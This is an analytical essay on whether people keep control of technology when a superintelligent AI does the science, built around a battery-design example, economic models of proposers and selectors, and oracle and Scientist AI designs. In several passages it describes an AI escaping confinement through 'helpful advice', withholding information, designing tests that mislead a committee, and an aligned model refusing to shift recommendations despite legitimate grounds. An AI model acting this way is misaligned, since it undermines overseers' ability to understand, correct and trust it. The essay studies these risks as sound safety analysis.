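# Human Control of Technology When Superintelligent AI Supplies the Science

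## The question and what would count as control

Human control of technology means, roughly, that people decide which technologies are created and what happens to them afterwards. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work, would put that control in doubt because it could supply the discoveries, designs and materials from which technology is made. People would then need a different role. They might keep strong control, like a client who chooses among an architect's plans and can reject them all, or they might be able to do little more than accept the technologies that result.

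In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly. It could provide a vaccine against a new virus, a proof that a computer can check, or the structure of a protein that no one has imaged. It gives no reasons, and people may be unable to work them out. Heidari and Mohseni think most people would use the answers, and should. People would still have to choose what to ask and judge what the answers meant for their own lives. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

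An oracle that never errs still has discretion when a request has more than one correct answer. A question about whether a conjecture is true has only one, but a request for a vaccine has many, and they differ in price, side effects and who can manufacture them. By returning one of them, the oracle also settles those matters, unless the person asking specified them.

AI systems already generate hypotheses, run analyses and write papers, as Heidari and Mohseni describe, and in mathematics, theoretical computer science and large simulation studies they can do almost all of the execution of research. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model, with new results in both fields of theory. How much people can hand over to AI varies by discipline. In ethnography the relationship between the researcher and the people studied is itself the method,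 so replacing the researcher with an AI changes the research.

### Where the question comes from

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician Irving John Good expected that a sufficiently capable machine would design a better one, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he added that human scientists "might have to take a back seat" and that the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions. He wanted a single such oracle, controlled by the United Nations.

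The best-known version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good (1965) called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because it makes the method of control one more thing that people receive from the machine.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did not believe such a machine would be docile. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he quoted Good's passage and replied that the machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also considered a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. This is close to the modern idea of an AI that proposes while people select. Vinge thought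 confinement impractical, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the essay. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open discussion followed on a mailing list. Two of Vinge's replies bear on human control. Vinge found it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people they left behind. Vinge also recalled an earlier suggestion that after such a change any goal might be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively, followed by the question "So, what do you do after that, Human?" Vinge granted that some clear goals would stay out of reach. But if the suggestion is even roughly right, a lot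 depends on who states the goals and what happens to wishes that nobody can state or measure.

### From a question to a battery

In a simplified account, seven steps lead from science to a technology in use: choosing the question, generating hypotheses, designing, testing, selecting, deploying and revising. To see where people could make decisions in this process, suppose an energy ministry wants to store solar power overnight and has a superintelligent AI to work with.

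The ministry has to choose a question. It could ask for the cheapest storage, for storage made from minerals mined at home, or for batteries that cannot catch fire in a block of flats, and each request would lead to a different search. Officials can make this choice themselves, perhaps after consulting the public, or they can ask the AI what they ought to ask. Suppose they ask for the cheapest storage. The AI then generates hypotheses by working through several million compounds, and predicts that a certain sodium oxide will survive ten thousand charges. People can rule out toxic elements in advance or demand rival candidates, but nobody will look through the millions of compounds that the AI rejected.

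Designing a cell around the oxide means choosing a coating, an electrolyte and a factory process. These choices involve hundreds of trade-offs, such as faster charging against a shorter life, and officials could realistically settle only a handful of them. In testing, robots charge, heat and puncture the cells, and people decide what counts as a pass. That decision is partly a question of values. Heidari and Mohseni give the example of how much evidence is enough when an error would have serious consequences.

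A committee then receives three cells, with a report on each, and selects one or rejects all three. Deploying the chosen cell takes permits, factories, loans and customers, so regulators, banks and households share the decision, though most of them never consider the oxide. Revising starts when something goes wrong. Six summers later, the cells begin to swell in hot towns, and someone has to notice and then choose between a recall, a repair and a return to the old batteries. If no person can explain the oxide, the ministry will probably give the problem to the AI and repeat the process.

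The choice of question decided more than the committee's vote will, although the committee meeting looks like the moment of control. All three cells came from a search for a cheap battery. If the people in the flats would have preferred one that cannot burn, the committee probably won't find it among the three.

Heidari and Mohseni propose that public institutions and affected communities should have authority over the goals, priorities and uses of research, and researchers over hypotheses, methods and interpretation, with some decisions shared. In the battery case, the ministry and the public would decide what the research is for and how its results are used, and scientists would direct the research itself. A superintelligent AI would do nearly all of that research, so the scientists' authority would be the hardest to exercise in practice.

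### Two ministries, one signature

Two countries could adopt the same sodium cell in different ways. In one, officials debate what to ask for, send back the AI's first list, and then choose this slower-charging cell from the AI's proposals because they value its longer life. In the other, officials let the AI choose the question and approve the top entry on its ranked list, as they always do. People in the second country use a material that AI produced, but they do not direct the outcome.

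The two cases look alike from outside, because a minister signs in both countries and the same batteries go into the same kind of cellar. The signature proves that the minister had formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision, but not how much influence the minister had. Heidari and Mohseni face this difficulty in writing rules for scientists, since no one can observe whether a human "chose" a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first. They therefore ask for things that others can check: a named person should answer for each choice, endorse it for reasons they can state, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal.

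This is sensible, but the three requirements differ in strength. The second minister can be named as easily as the first, and can also give good reasons, because the AI's report contains them. The two countries differ only in the minister's authority to reject proposals, which outsiders will find the hardest requirement to verify. A long run of agreement with the AI does not show whether the minister had that authority, because the minister may have been unable to disagree or may simply have found the proposals good.

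### Steering

The two ministries differ in what would have happened if their officials had wanted something else. People steer an outcome if, had they wanted a different one, it would have changed to match. Suppose the officials in both countries had cared most about fire safety. In the first country, they would have asked for something else and, if a safer battery was possible, got it. In the second, the same sodium cell would have gone into the same cellars.

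Several details of the definition matter:

- The change has to go in the wanted direction. A ministry whose interventions scramble the result has influence, but it does not steer.
- The alternative has to be feasible. Nobody loses control because physics rules out the battery they would have liked.
- Steering comes in degrees. Officials may be able to shift the price and the colour of the casing and be unable to stop the programme.
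- The definition needs a "who". An outcome can follow the wishes of an AI company's managers closely and those of the public hardly at all.

The definition also takes people's wants as given. If the AI's own reports led the officials to want the sodium cell, the outcome may match what they want, and would change if they wanted something else, but the AI has still determined what they want. A full account of control would have to consider where people's wants came from.

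Being present, understanding the evidence and being held responsible can each be mistaken for steering. An official can sit in every meeting without changing anything, or read and understand every test report without having any way to act on it. A law can make the minister liable for fires even if the minister could not have prevented them.

Being well served is the most tempting substitute for control. The people in the second country may have an excellent battery that fits every wish they have. They are well served as long as the outcome suits their current wants, but to steer, they also need the outcome to follow if those wants change. While things go well, nobody will notice the difference until people change their minds.

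### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have worked on a closely related idea, "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted humans to keep control of lethal decisions but had no detailed theory of what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes one, starting from the claim that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person whose job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but may lack both the information and the options to affect anything that matters.

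Their theory has two necessary conditions. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They base the form of this condition on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, the system must be one that would have behaved differently if the relevant human reasons had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies, but did so by responding to the snow behind the wolves. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

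Tracking is a relation between reasons and behaviour, so it doesn't require anyone to operate the machine directly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts it with classic engineering theories of control, which stress the causal, operational link between a controller and a machine. The reasons must be human, but they may belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator.

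The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one requirement, so neither satisfies the condition. An AI company and an energy ministry could easily end up in the same position over a battery.

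Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses that an organisation cannot meet the tracing condition just by making someone responsible. The person also needs suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act on the responsibility. In Kozlovski's example, a personnel manager named Herbert turns down an applicant because an accredited hiring system recommended rejection. The decision is on record as Herbert's, but the reason for the outcome was the system's bias against Black women.

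Tracking is nearly the same as the steering test, especially since later writers use "reasons" loosely to include goals, plans and values as well as strictly moral considerations. Tracing adds a further condition. Suppose an AI predicts what people want and builds it without asking anyone. The outcome would change with their wishes, so the AI would pass the steering test read literally, and it might pass tracking too. It would fail tracing if nobody understood what it could do. Whether people would lose anything of value in such a world is a separate question, because control in this theory does not guarantee good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control.

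Whether anyone can meet the tracing condition for science that comes from a superintelligence depends largely on what "understand" means. Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves this open, so it could mean knowing how a system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. A ministry with long experience of an oracle's answers might qualify under the first, weaker reading, but probably no human would under the second.

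Kozlovski's main objection, which applies to both tracking and tracing, is that reasons do not always favour a single option once they are weighed against each other. Suppose the sodium cell is cheaper, a rival lasts longer, and the ministry's reasons do not settle which is better. An AI could respond correctly to all of those reasons and recommend either one. If it presents only the sodium cell to the committee, it has made a choice that the ministry's reasons left open, and the committee may never learn that there was a choice.

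## How much power a chooser has when another party writes the options

A committee that receives one battery design from an AI can approve or refuse it. The committee's power depends on what happens after a refusal and on how much it knows about the design. Political scientists and economists have analyzed both factors in some detail, mostly with public officials, company managers and expert advisers in mind. In their models, one party, the proposer, writes the options, and another, the selector, decides.

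### Take it or leave it

In many parts of the United States, local officials draft a budget and residents vote on it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled these votes in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. The officials have agenda control, the power to decide which options reach the voters, so residents can only accept the officials' budget or get the fallback. The law fixes the fallback in advance, and it may be last year's budget or nothing. Officials who want to spend as much as possible, and who know how people will vote, propose the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

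Suppose that battery designs differ in only one respect, so each can be placed on a line. The selector's ideal design is at 0, the proposer's is at 8, and each prefers designs closer to its ideal. If the fallback after a refusal is 2, the selector will accept anything between −2 and 2. The proposer offers 2, the acceptable design nearest to 8, and the selector ends up no better off than if it had refused. If the fallback is 10, the selector will accept anything between −10 and 10, so the proposer offers 8 and gets it. The selector could refuse in both cases, but that right gave it much less power when the fallback was worse.

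Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Under cost-benefit analysis, the best new bridge would normally be the same whatever state the old one was in. But when the department controls the proposal, the approved bridge gets more expensive as the old one gets worse. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve more than any of them wants to spend.

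They also suggested a test in Oregon, where each school district could spend a certain amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending and growing by 6% a year. If voters got the budget they wanted, spending in 1916 should not affect budgets decades later. If agenda control matters, districts with a low base should spend more, because their voters face a worse fallback if they vote no.

The model implies that attempts to tighten control can backfire. In the 1970s Congress was considering "zero-base" reviews, in which legislators would have to justify each federal programme afresh every five years. Romer and Rosenthal argued that these reviews could strengthen the agencies whenever legislators were unwilling to lose a programme, because rejecting an agency's proposal would leave them with little or nothing. A licence for an AI-designed battery that expires every five years could have the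 same effect. If the country has closed its other battery factories, or rivals have moved on to the new cells, the ministry will accept almost any terms when the licence runs out. It would have more power if a decent older battery were still in production.

Even with a good fallback, a veto gives the selector very little control over the outcome. If the fallback is again 2 but the selector's ideal is −3 instead of 0, the proposer still offers 2 and the selector still accepts it. The veto stops the proposer from going past 2, but every selector with an ideal below 2 gets 2.

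A chooser who can refuse and wait for a better offer may do better, as long as waiting does little harm. But repetition can also help the proposer. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) analyses how officials could exploit a sequence of elections.

A second proposer can give the selector control over the result. Suppose the fallback is 10, one AI's ideal is 8 and another's is −8. Each submits a design, and the selector, whose ideal is 0, takes the closer one. If the first AI offers 8, the second can win with −7. The first would then do better by offering 6, and the two keep moving closer to 0 until both offer 0. If the selector's ideal were −3 instead, both would end up offering −3.

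If both AIs have their ideal at 8, neither has a reason to undercut the other, and the selector gets 8 as before. If their ideals are 8 and 5, the selector gets 5. A second proposer biased in the same direction as the first helps the selector only if it is less biased.

This example assumes that the selector can see where each design lies on the line. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the right to propose would lead to the median voter's ideal or whether some of the monopoly power would survive.

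### Formal and real authority

The voters in these models know exactly what they are voting on, but people who approve the work of an AI that far surpasses them may not. Damien Sullivan (1998), in the mailing-list discussion of Vinge's essay, pointed out that people already decide this way: "a human CEO makes decisions based on superhuman levels of prior processing". He meant that companies are a kind of superintelligence. It is less clear how much the chief executive of such a company really decides.

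Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, wrote the standard model of this problem. A boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At the start all the projects look alike, and at least one would do serious damage. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. What happens next depends on who knows what:

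- If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes.
- If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be much worse.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The boss has formal authority in all three cases. The subordinate has real authority, meaning actual influence over the decision, whenever the boss approves his proposal without knowing better, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

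Her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of investigating. B is what her favourite project is worth to her, and α is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Aghion and Tirole call α a congruence parameter because it measures how well his choices serve her.

In this example, a person is the boss and an AI is the subordinate. In the first case, the person is informed with probability 0.7 and the AI with probability 0.5. In the second case, the AI is far ahead, so the person is informed with probability 0.05 and the AI with probability 0.99. The payoffs below use B = 1 and exclude the cost of investigating.

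| | Person 0.7, AI 0.5 | Person 0.05, AI 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on their own knowledge | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Person approves the AI's proposal | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Nothing happens | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Person's payoff if α = 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Person's payoff if α = 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

If the AI's proposals are worth 0.9 of the person's ideal, the person gains from the move to the second case despite losing nearly all real authority. If the proposals are worth only 0.3, the same move reduces the person's payoff by more than half. The two cases are equally good for the person when this fraction, α, is about 0.82.

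The last two rows can also describe one person who changes their mind. Suppose the AI's proposals are worth 0.9 to them today. Tomorrow they want something different, but the AI keeps proposing the same kind of thing, which is now worth 0.3 to them. In the first case, their payoff falls from 0.84 to 0.75, because they can usually pick their new favourite themselves. In the second, it falls from 0.90 to 0.33.

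These examples hold E fixed, but in the full model the boss chooses how hard to investigate. A little more knowledge is worth (1 − αe)B to her. With α at 0.9, this is 0.55B when the AI is informed half the time and about 0.11B when it is informed 99% of the time. So as a trusted AI becomes very capable, a person's reason to check its work falls to about a fifth of what it was, and they may sensibly stop checking even if nobody deceives or pressures them.

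Overload and urgency have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with many subordinates knows less about each one's work and approves more of it unread. They also consider a product that will become obsolete on a fixed date, so each month spent investigating it is a month of lost sales. The shorter the product's life, the less the boss investigates, and if α is high enough she approves at once. This could matter a lot if an AI produced a better battery every few months, since a careful review might take longer than the battery stayed useful.

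Aghion and Tirole also ask whether the subordinate would help the boss investigate. In their basic model, he gains from making her better informed only if the value he gets from her favourite project, divided by the value he gets from his own, exceeds e, the probability that he is informed. An AI with its own aims that is informed 99% of the time would help only if the person's favourite project were worth more than 99% as much to it as its own. Otherwise it would do better to keep quiet and rely on the person's approval.

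In one respect the model fits people better than AI. A human subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so a company can gain by letting him decide. Aghion and Tirole think the best-run organisations keep bosses somewhat overloaded for this reason. An AI might search just as hard however often people reject its proposals. If so, people could keep the right to reject them without reducing the AI's effort.

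An uninformed chooser can still have some power. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the boss approves blindly because any project her subordinate likes does her at least no harm. In a footnote, they add a project that would harm her. If the subordinate can prove facts about the projects, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful one. A ministry could demand proof that a battery cell will not catch fire, even if nobody there could have designed it. How much this achieves depends on what people can verify.

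*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) applies the distinction between formal and effective authority to research. An AI that controls which hypotheses and evidence people see can shape the decision without any right to approve it. The paper treats human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

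Aghion and Tirole give another reason why a long run of agreement is hard to interpret. A subordinate may never propose a project he knows will be rejected, so a boss with enough power to deter bad proposals will seldom have to overrule him.

### Choosing by an imperfect score

A ministry could also ask for a hundred designs and choose among them itself. Suppose the true quality of the designs follows a normal distribution. The best of the 100 will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. A selector with perfect judgement would find it, but a real selector sees a score, which is the true quality plus some error.

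If the error has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the spread of the designs, the true value of the top-scoring design will be about 1.8 above the mean on average. If the standard deviation is 3, the figure is about 0.8. In general, it is 2.5 divided by √(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. When σ is 3, the winning score will be nearly 8, so about nine tenths of the winner's apparent advantage is error.

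Longer lists do little to make up for poor judgement. The best of a million designs is about 4.9 standard deviations above average, but a selector whose error is 3 standard deviations can expect to pick one only about 1.5 above average. A selector with an error of 1 can expect a better design than that from a list of 100. But people can benefit from a better proposer even if they judge poorly. If the average design improves by three standard deviations, a person who picks at random from the new designs can expect a better one than a perfect judge would have found in a list of 100 old ones.

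The chooser also has less power when the proposer's options differ little in the quality the chooser cares about. Suppose the ministry cares about fire safety, but the AI was looking for cheap batteries and returns 100 cells that are almost equally safe, with a spread in safety of 0.1 instead of 1. With an error of 1, the ministry's expected gain in safety drops from 1.8 to about 0.025, which is barely better than choosing at random, even though the list is as long as before.

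Information theory gives another measure of how little a selector contributes. A choice among 100 options supplies under 7 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a design consists of a thousand yes-or-no details, the proposer settles nearly all of them. Ordinary English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a one-page specification could supply a couple of thousand bits if the AI follows it. This helps to explain why the ministry's choice of question could decide more than the committee's vote. Bits don't measure importance, however, since the decision whether to build a weapon at all takes only one.

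### When the proposer also supplies the information

So far the selector's errors have been random, but they may not be if the AI writes the report as well as the design. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. The sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check it, which economists call cheap talk. The sender wants a somewhat different action from the one that would suit the receiver.

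Suppose the committee must choose what percentage of a country's batteries will use the sodium cell. It wants to match the right percentage but considers every figure equally likely. The AI knows the right percentage but always wants 10 points more. Each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen percentage and the one it wants. If the committee believed exact reports, the AI would add 10 points to the true figure. The committee would learn to subtract 10, the AI would then add more, and the committee would soon learn nothing from exact reports.

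In this example, the AI can credibly report only whether the figure is below or above 30. The committee then chooses the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. When the true figure is exactly 30, the AI would like 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If the AI wanted only 1 point more than the committee, seven different reports could be credible. If it wanted at least 25 points more, no report would be credible.

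Crawford and Sobel found that, in general, the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls into. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike. A rational committee advised by an AI is not fooled on average, but it learns much less than the AI knows.

A sender who designs the test can do more. The theory of such cases is called Bayesian persuasion, which *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) traces to Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011. The sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing its messages based on what it observes. The receiver knows the rule, updates their beliefs correctly and does what seems best to them.

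Suppose a new cell has a 30% chance of being safe, and the committee approves any cell that is at least as likely to be safe as not. An AI that wants approval designs a test that every safe cell passes, but so do three in seven unsafe cells. Overall, 60% of cells pass and half of those are safe, so the committee approves every cell that passes. It approves twice as many cells as are safe, even though it knows how the test works and nobody has lied to it. With a perfect test, it would have approved exactly the safe ones.

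Giving more people a vote does not solve the problem. An *American Economic Review* article of November 2016 describes a politician who designs what voters will learn about a proposal, gets it approved every time, and leaves every voter worse off. Suppose three regions have one vote each. A new technology will benefit one region by 3 and harm each of the others by 2, and the voters have no idea which region will benefit. All three would reject it, since each has only a one-in-three chance of gaining.

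An AI that knows the answer then truthfully names one region that will not benefit. The other two now have an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 2, so they vote in favour and win. The AI can do this whichever region stands to benefit. Before hearing the report, each region would expect to do better without it.

### Rival advisers

One might expect competition to help here, as it did on the line. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies a decision maker with two perfectly informed but biased experts. Consulting both rather than just one helps if they lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean the same way. The published version (2001) adds that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

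The earlier version also warns that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value", which limits what the example with ideals of 8 and −8 can show. In that example, the selector could see every design, and the proposers had to undercut each other however extreme they were. But advisers who only talk can be so biased that the selector has no reason to believe either of them.

Collina and colleagues apply the idea to competing AI companies and reach a more hopeful result. They suppose that no company's AI shares the user's aims, but that some weighted mix of the AIs' aims comes close to the user's. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI aims to help the patients but also favors its sponsor's drugs. Because any extra sale for one company is a lost sale for another, the commercial interests cancel out when all the relevant companies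 take part, and the average of the AIs' aims matches the doctor's.

The two proposers at 8 and −8 meet this condition exactly if their losses grow with the square of distance. A design at x gives them losses of (x − 8)² and (x + 8)², which average x² + 64. This is the selector's loss plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice. Proposers at 5 and 8 fail the condition because every mix of their aims has its ideal between 5 and 8.

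When the condition holds, Collina and colleagues prove that competition can leave the user about as well off as a single perfectly aligned AI would. In one version, the user consults all the AIs, and the result requires that a perfectly aligned AI could have led the user to the best action. In another, the user evaluates each AI and then signs up with the one that serves them best.

They also tested how easily the condition might hold. A language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under a handwritten prompt, which stood in for the human. It then judged them again under up to 100 rewordings of that prompt, which stood in for different AIs. The best mix of the rewordings matched the "human" judgments substantially more closely than any single rewording did. They found the same with film ratings and real people's answers to opinion polls.

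The rewordings were all attempts to express the same instructions, so their errors had a good chance of cancelling out. AI companies may share training data, methods and commercial interests, so their AIs could all err in the same direction. A hundred such AIs would be like a hundred proposers at 8. The polling result is better evidence because real people supplied the answers.

A second difficulty is that the model assumes the user knows how each AI will respond in conversation, or can at least measure how well each one serves them. That is reasonable for a film recommender, but much less so for a superintelligence whose advice may take decades to prove right or wrong. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) derives bounds on how well a person can do when their only adviser is misaligned, though for a narrow task in which the person has to get a string of yes-or-no answers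 right.

### If the AI has no aims of its own

Nearly all of these results assume a proposer with its own preference about the outcome. The highway department wants a bigger bridge, the subordinate has a favourite project, and the biased sender always wants 10 points more. An AI may have no such preference. If it offers the design nearest to the selector's ideal, the outcome is at 0 on the line whether the fallback is 2 or 10, so a bad fallback no longer matters. The AI would also have no reason to make its reports vague or design misleading tests.

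Someone still has to decide what such an AI looks for. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent without ambition is "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its objective, its available actions and the data it relies on. If a company sets the objective at 8, the selector faces the same offers as before, but the company now benefits.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines this problem for organisations that buy AI advice. The vendor trains the model towards certain values, the organisation writes the prompts, and the user asks the questions. The organisation can shift the AI's recommendations only within limits the vendor has set.

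Park uses a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions to calculate the shift needed to reverse a recommendation. If the AI recommends option B 90% of the time under neutral conditions, moving it to an even split takes a shift of about 0.51 units. The shift rises to 1.61 if the AI recommends B 99% of the time, and to 2.76 at 99.9%. An AI's recommendation is therefore hard to reverse when it nearly always gives the same answer, however good the organisation's reasons are.

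Park's experiments measure steering almost directly, by testing whether a model's recommendation changes when the organisation's priorities do. They used 20 business decisions with two options each, and compared a Llama model before and after its alignment training. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate grounds for doing so. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Some of this rigidity is deliberate, since a vendor that wants to prevent dangerous advice has to make some recommendations hard to obtain. The same training also changed which groups' interests the model ranked highest, which is harder to defend as a safety measure.

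An AI can also serve people badly without anyone intending it. If a ministry asks for cheap batteries and forgets to mention fire safety, the AI's proposals may be worth only 0.3 times as much to the ministry as the proposals it would have liked best (α = 0.3). In Aghion and Tirole's formula, a low α reduces the approver's payoff by the same amount whatever its cause.

The model of noisy selection is the least affected, because the proposer in it has no aims. Even a completely honest AI can give 100 designs to people who cannot tell which is best. Like the oracle that never errs, it also still has to settle the details that they left open.

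## AI systems built to answer and propose but not to act

A company can promise that its AI will only advise and that people will make the decisions, but it can later abandon that promise. Several researchers have tried to build this division of labour into the AI itself, so that it can supply answers and designs but either cannot carry them out or has no goals that would lead it to try.

### Oracles and their relatives

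The simplest design is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The person who asked decides what to do next. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control such a system in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), including isolating it physically and erasing its memory between questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

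The danger comes from the answers, because people act on them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that an oracle with aims of its own could pursue them through what it tells its users. Even the aim of being right could cause trouble, because an AI trying to make its predictions as accurate as possible in the long run would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

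In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with three other kinds of AI. Suppose a government wants to remove carbon dioxide from the air. It could ask an oracle which material absorbs the gas best. A genie would carry out one command, such as building a capture plant, and then wait for the next. A sovereign would have an open-ended mandate, perhaps to stabilise the climate, and would decide for itself how to fulfil it. A tool would be ordinary software with no goals, such as a program that simulates how gases stick to surfaces. The government can decide what to do next after each answer from the oracle or job by the genie, but once it starts the sovereign, it may never make another decision.

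Bostrom thought the boundaries between oracles, genies and tools were weaker than they look. A genie that described what it would build and waited for approval would leave people much the same choice as an oracle. An oracle that gave complete building instructions would be close to a genie if people simply followed them. A tool is no longer like ordinary software once it searches a huge space of plans for one that meets some criterion, because the plan it finds may meet the criterion in a way nobody wanted.

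### Oracles with a short list of answers

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested an oracle that can only pick from a short list of permitted answers. If people write the list, they keep agenda control. People then propose and the AI selects, which reverses the usual roles, but people still decide whether to act on its choice.

Suppose the government gives a superintelligence a list of ten known materials and asks which would capture carbon dioxide most cheaply. The reply carries about 3.3 bits of information, so it can convey little besides the answer. But the government wanted a superintelligence to find a material that nobody had thought of, and such a material can't be on the list.

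If an oracle may give only short answers, its users could still search for a new material by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the best material contains zinc. Twenty answers are enough to single out one material from a million. But together those answers specify a design chosen by the oracle, so limiting each one offers much less protection. A thousand choices from lists of ten carry about 3,300 bits, more than a page of ordinary English. This kind of oracle therefore works only if it treats each question as a separate task and has no stake in later ones. It is better suited to narrow decisions, such as which of three experiments to run first, than to discovery.

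Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, does not limit the length of answers. A random mechanism erases some answers before anyone can read them, and the oracle's score depends only on the accuracy of the erased answers. Influencing its readers cannot improve its score, because the answers people read don't count toward it. The drawback is that each answer describes what would happen if nobody read it.

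### Drexler's separate services

Vinge thought Eric Drexler's early plan for confining superhuman machines was impractical. Drexler later proposed limiting what each machine knows. His *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) starts from a situation in which AI can already improve itself, nobody understands its inner workings, and commercial pressure ensures that people will use it anyway.

Drexler would have such an AI build the most compact system that can still learn anything. This compactness should strip out facts about the world, along with any plans that depend on them. He points out that infants can learn a language without knowing any of its words at first. Engineers would then teach each copy a single speciality and record what they taught it. They could also restore each copy to a saved state after every task so that it did not build up knowledge from its work.

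Drexler's appendix describes an engineering service made from such specialists:

1. The user explains what they need to a program that handles conversation and sketches.
2. Another program turns this into a formal physical specification, and flags requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible.
3. Design generators propose candidates, and evaluators test them in simulation.
4. A further program explains the results to the user, who can change the requirements and start again.

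The user therefore makes the next decision after every round. If the user wants a carbon-capture material, a specialist that knows only surface chemistry can't favour a material because a particular company would win the contract, but it also can't warn that the only mine for one ingredient is in a country at war. People have to put such concerns in the specification or check for them afterwards.

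Drexler acknowledges that people could combine safe parts into an unsafe whole. It may also be very hard to judge what a system could infer from the facts it has. And he sees no sharp line between designing a circuit and planning a strategy, since both involve finding means to an end.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) extends the idea to a broad range of AI services, including services that develop other services. He argues that people could get superintelligent help with almost any task without building a single agent that does everything. People would keep more control if engineers combined the services for each project, because the engineers would make decisions throughout. If another service combined them, people might decide only what to ask for and whether to accept the result.

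### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025. Bengio and colleagues argue that, to be dangerous, an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals, and would affect the world only by answering questions with probabilities.

One part of the system generates theories to explain the data. Another part averages the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. Suppose two theories of how a carbon-capture material ages are equally simple and fit the data equally well. One predicts a 40% chance that the material will give off toxic fumes within ten years, and the other predicts no chance. The system should answer 20%, whereas an ordinary neural network might rely on only one theory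 and answer 40% or 0%.

The preference for simple theories should also count against theories that include a hidden agenda. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions would divide that weight by 1,024.

Human writing is a problem for this design because an AI that learns to imitate people may also pick up their drives. The training data therefore record each statement only as something a person claimed, and the system must separately estimate whether it is true.

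In research, the Scientist AI would suggest theories and then experiments likely to show which is right. People would run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. They would decide what to do next after each suggestion, though the AI would have chosen which experiments to suggest.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a more formal case that the design is safe. The design's central requirement is that training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause in the world. A separate guardrail checks each answer and withholds it if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of a specified harm too much.

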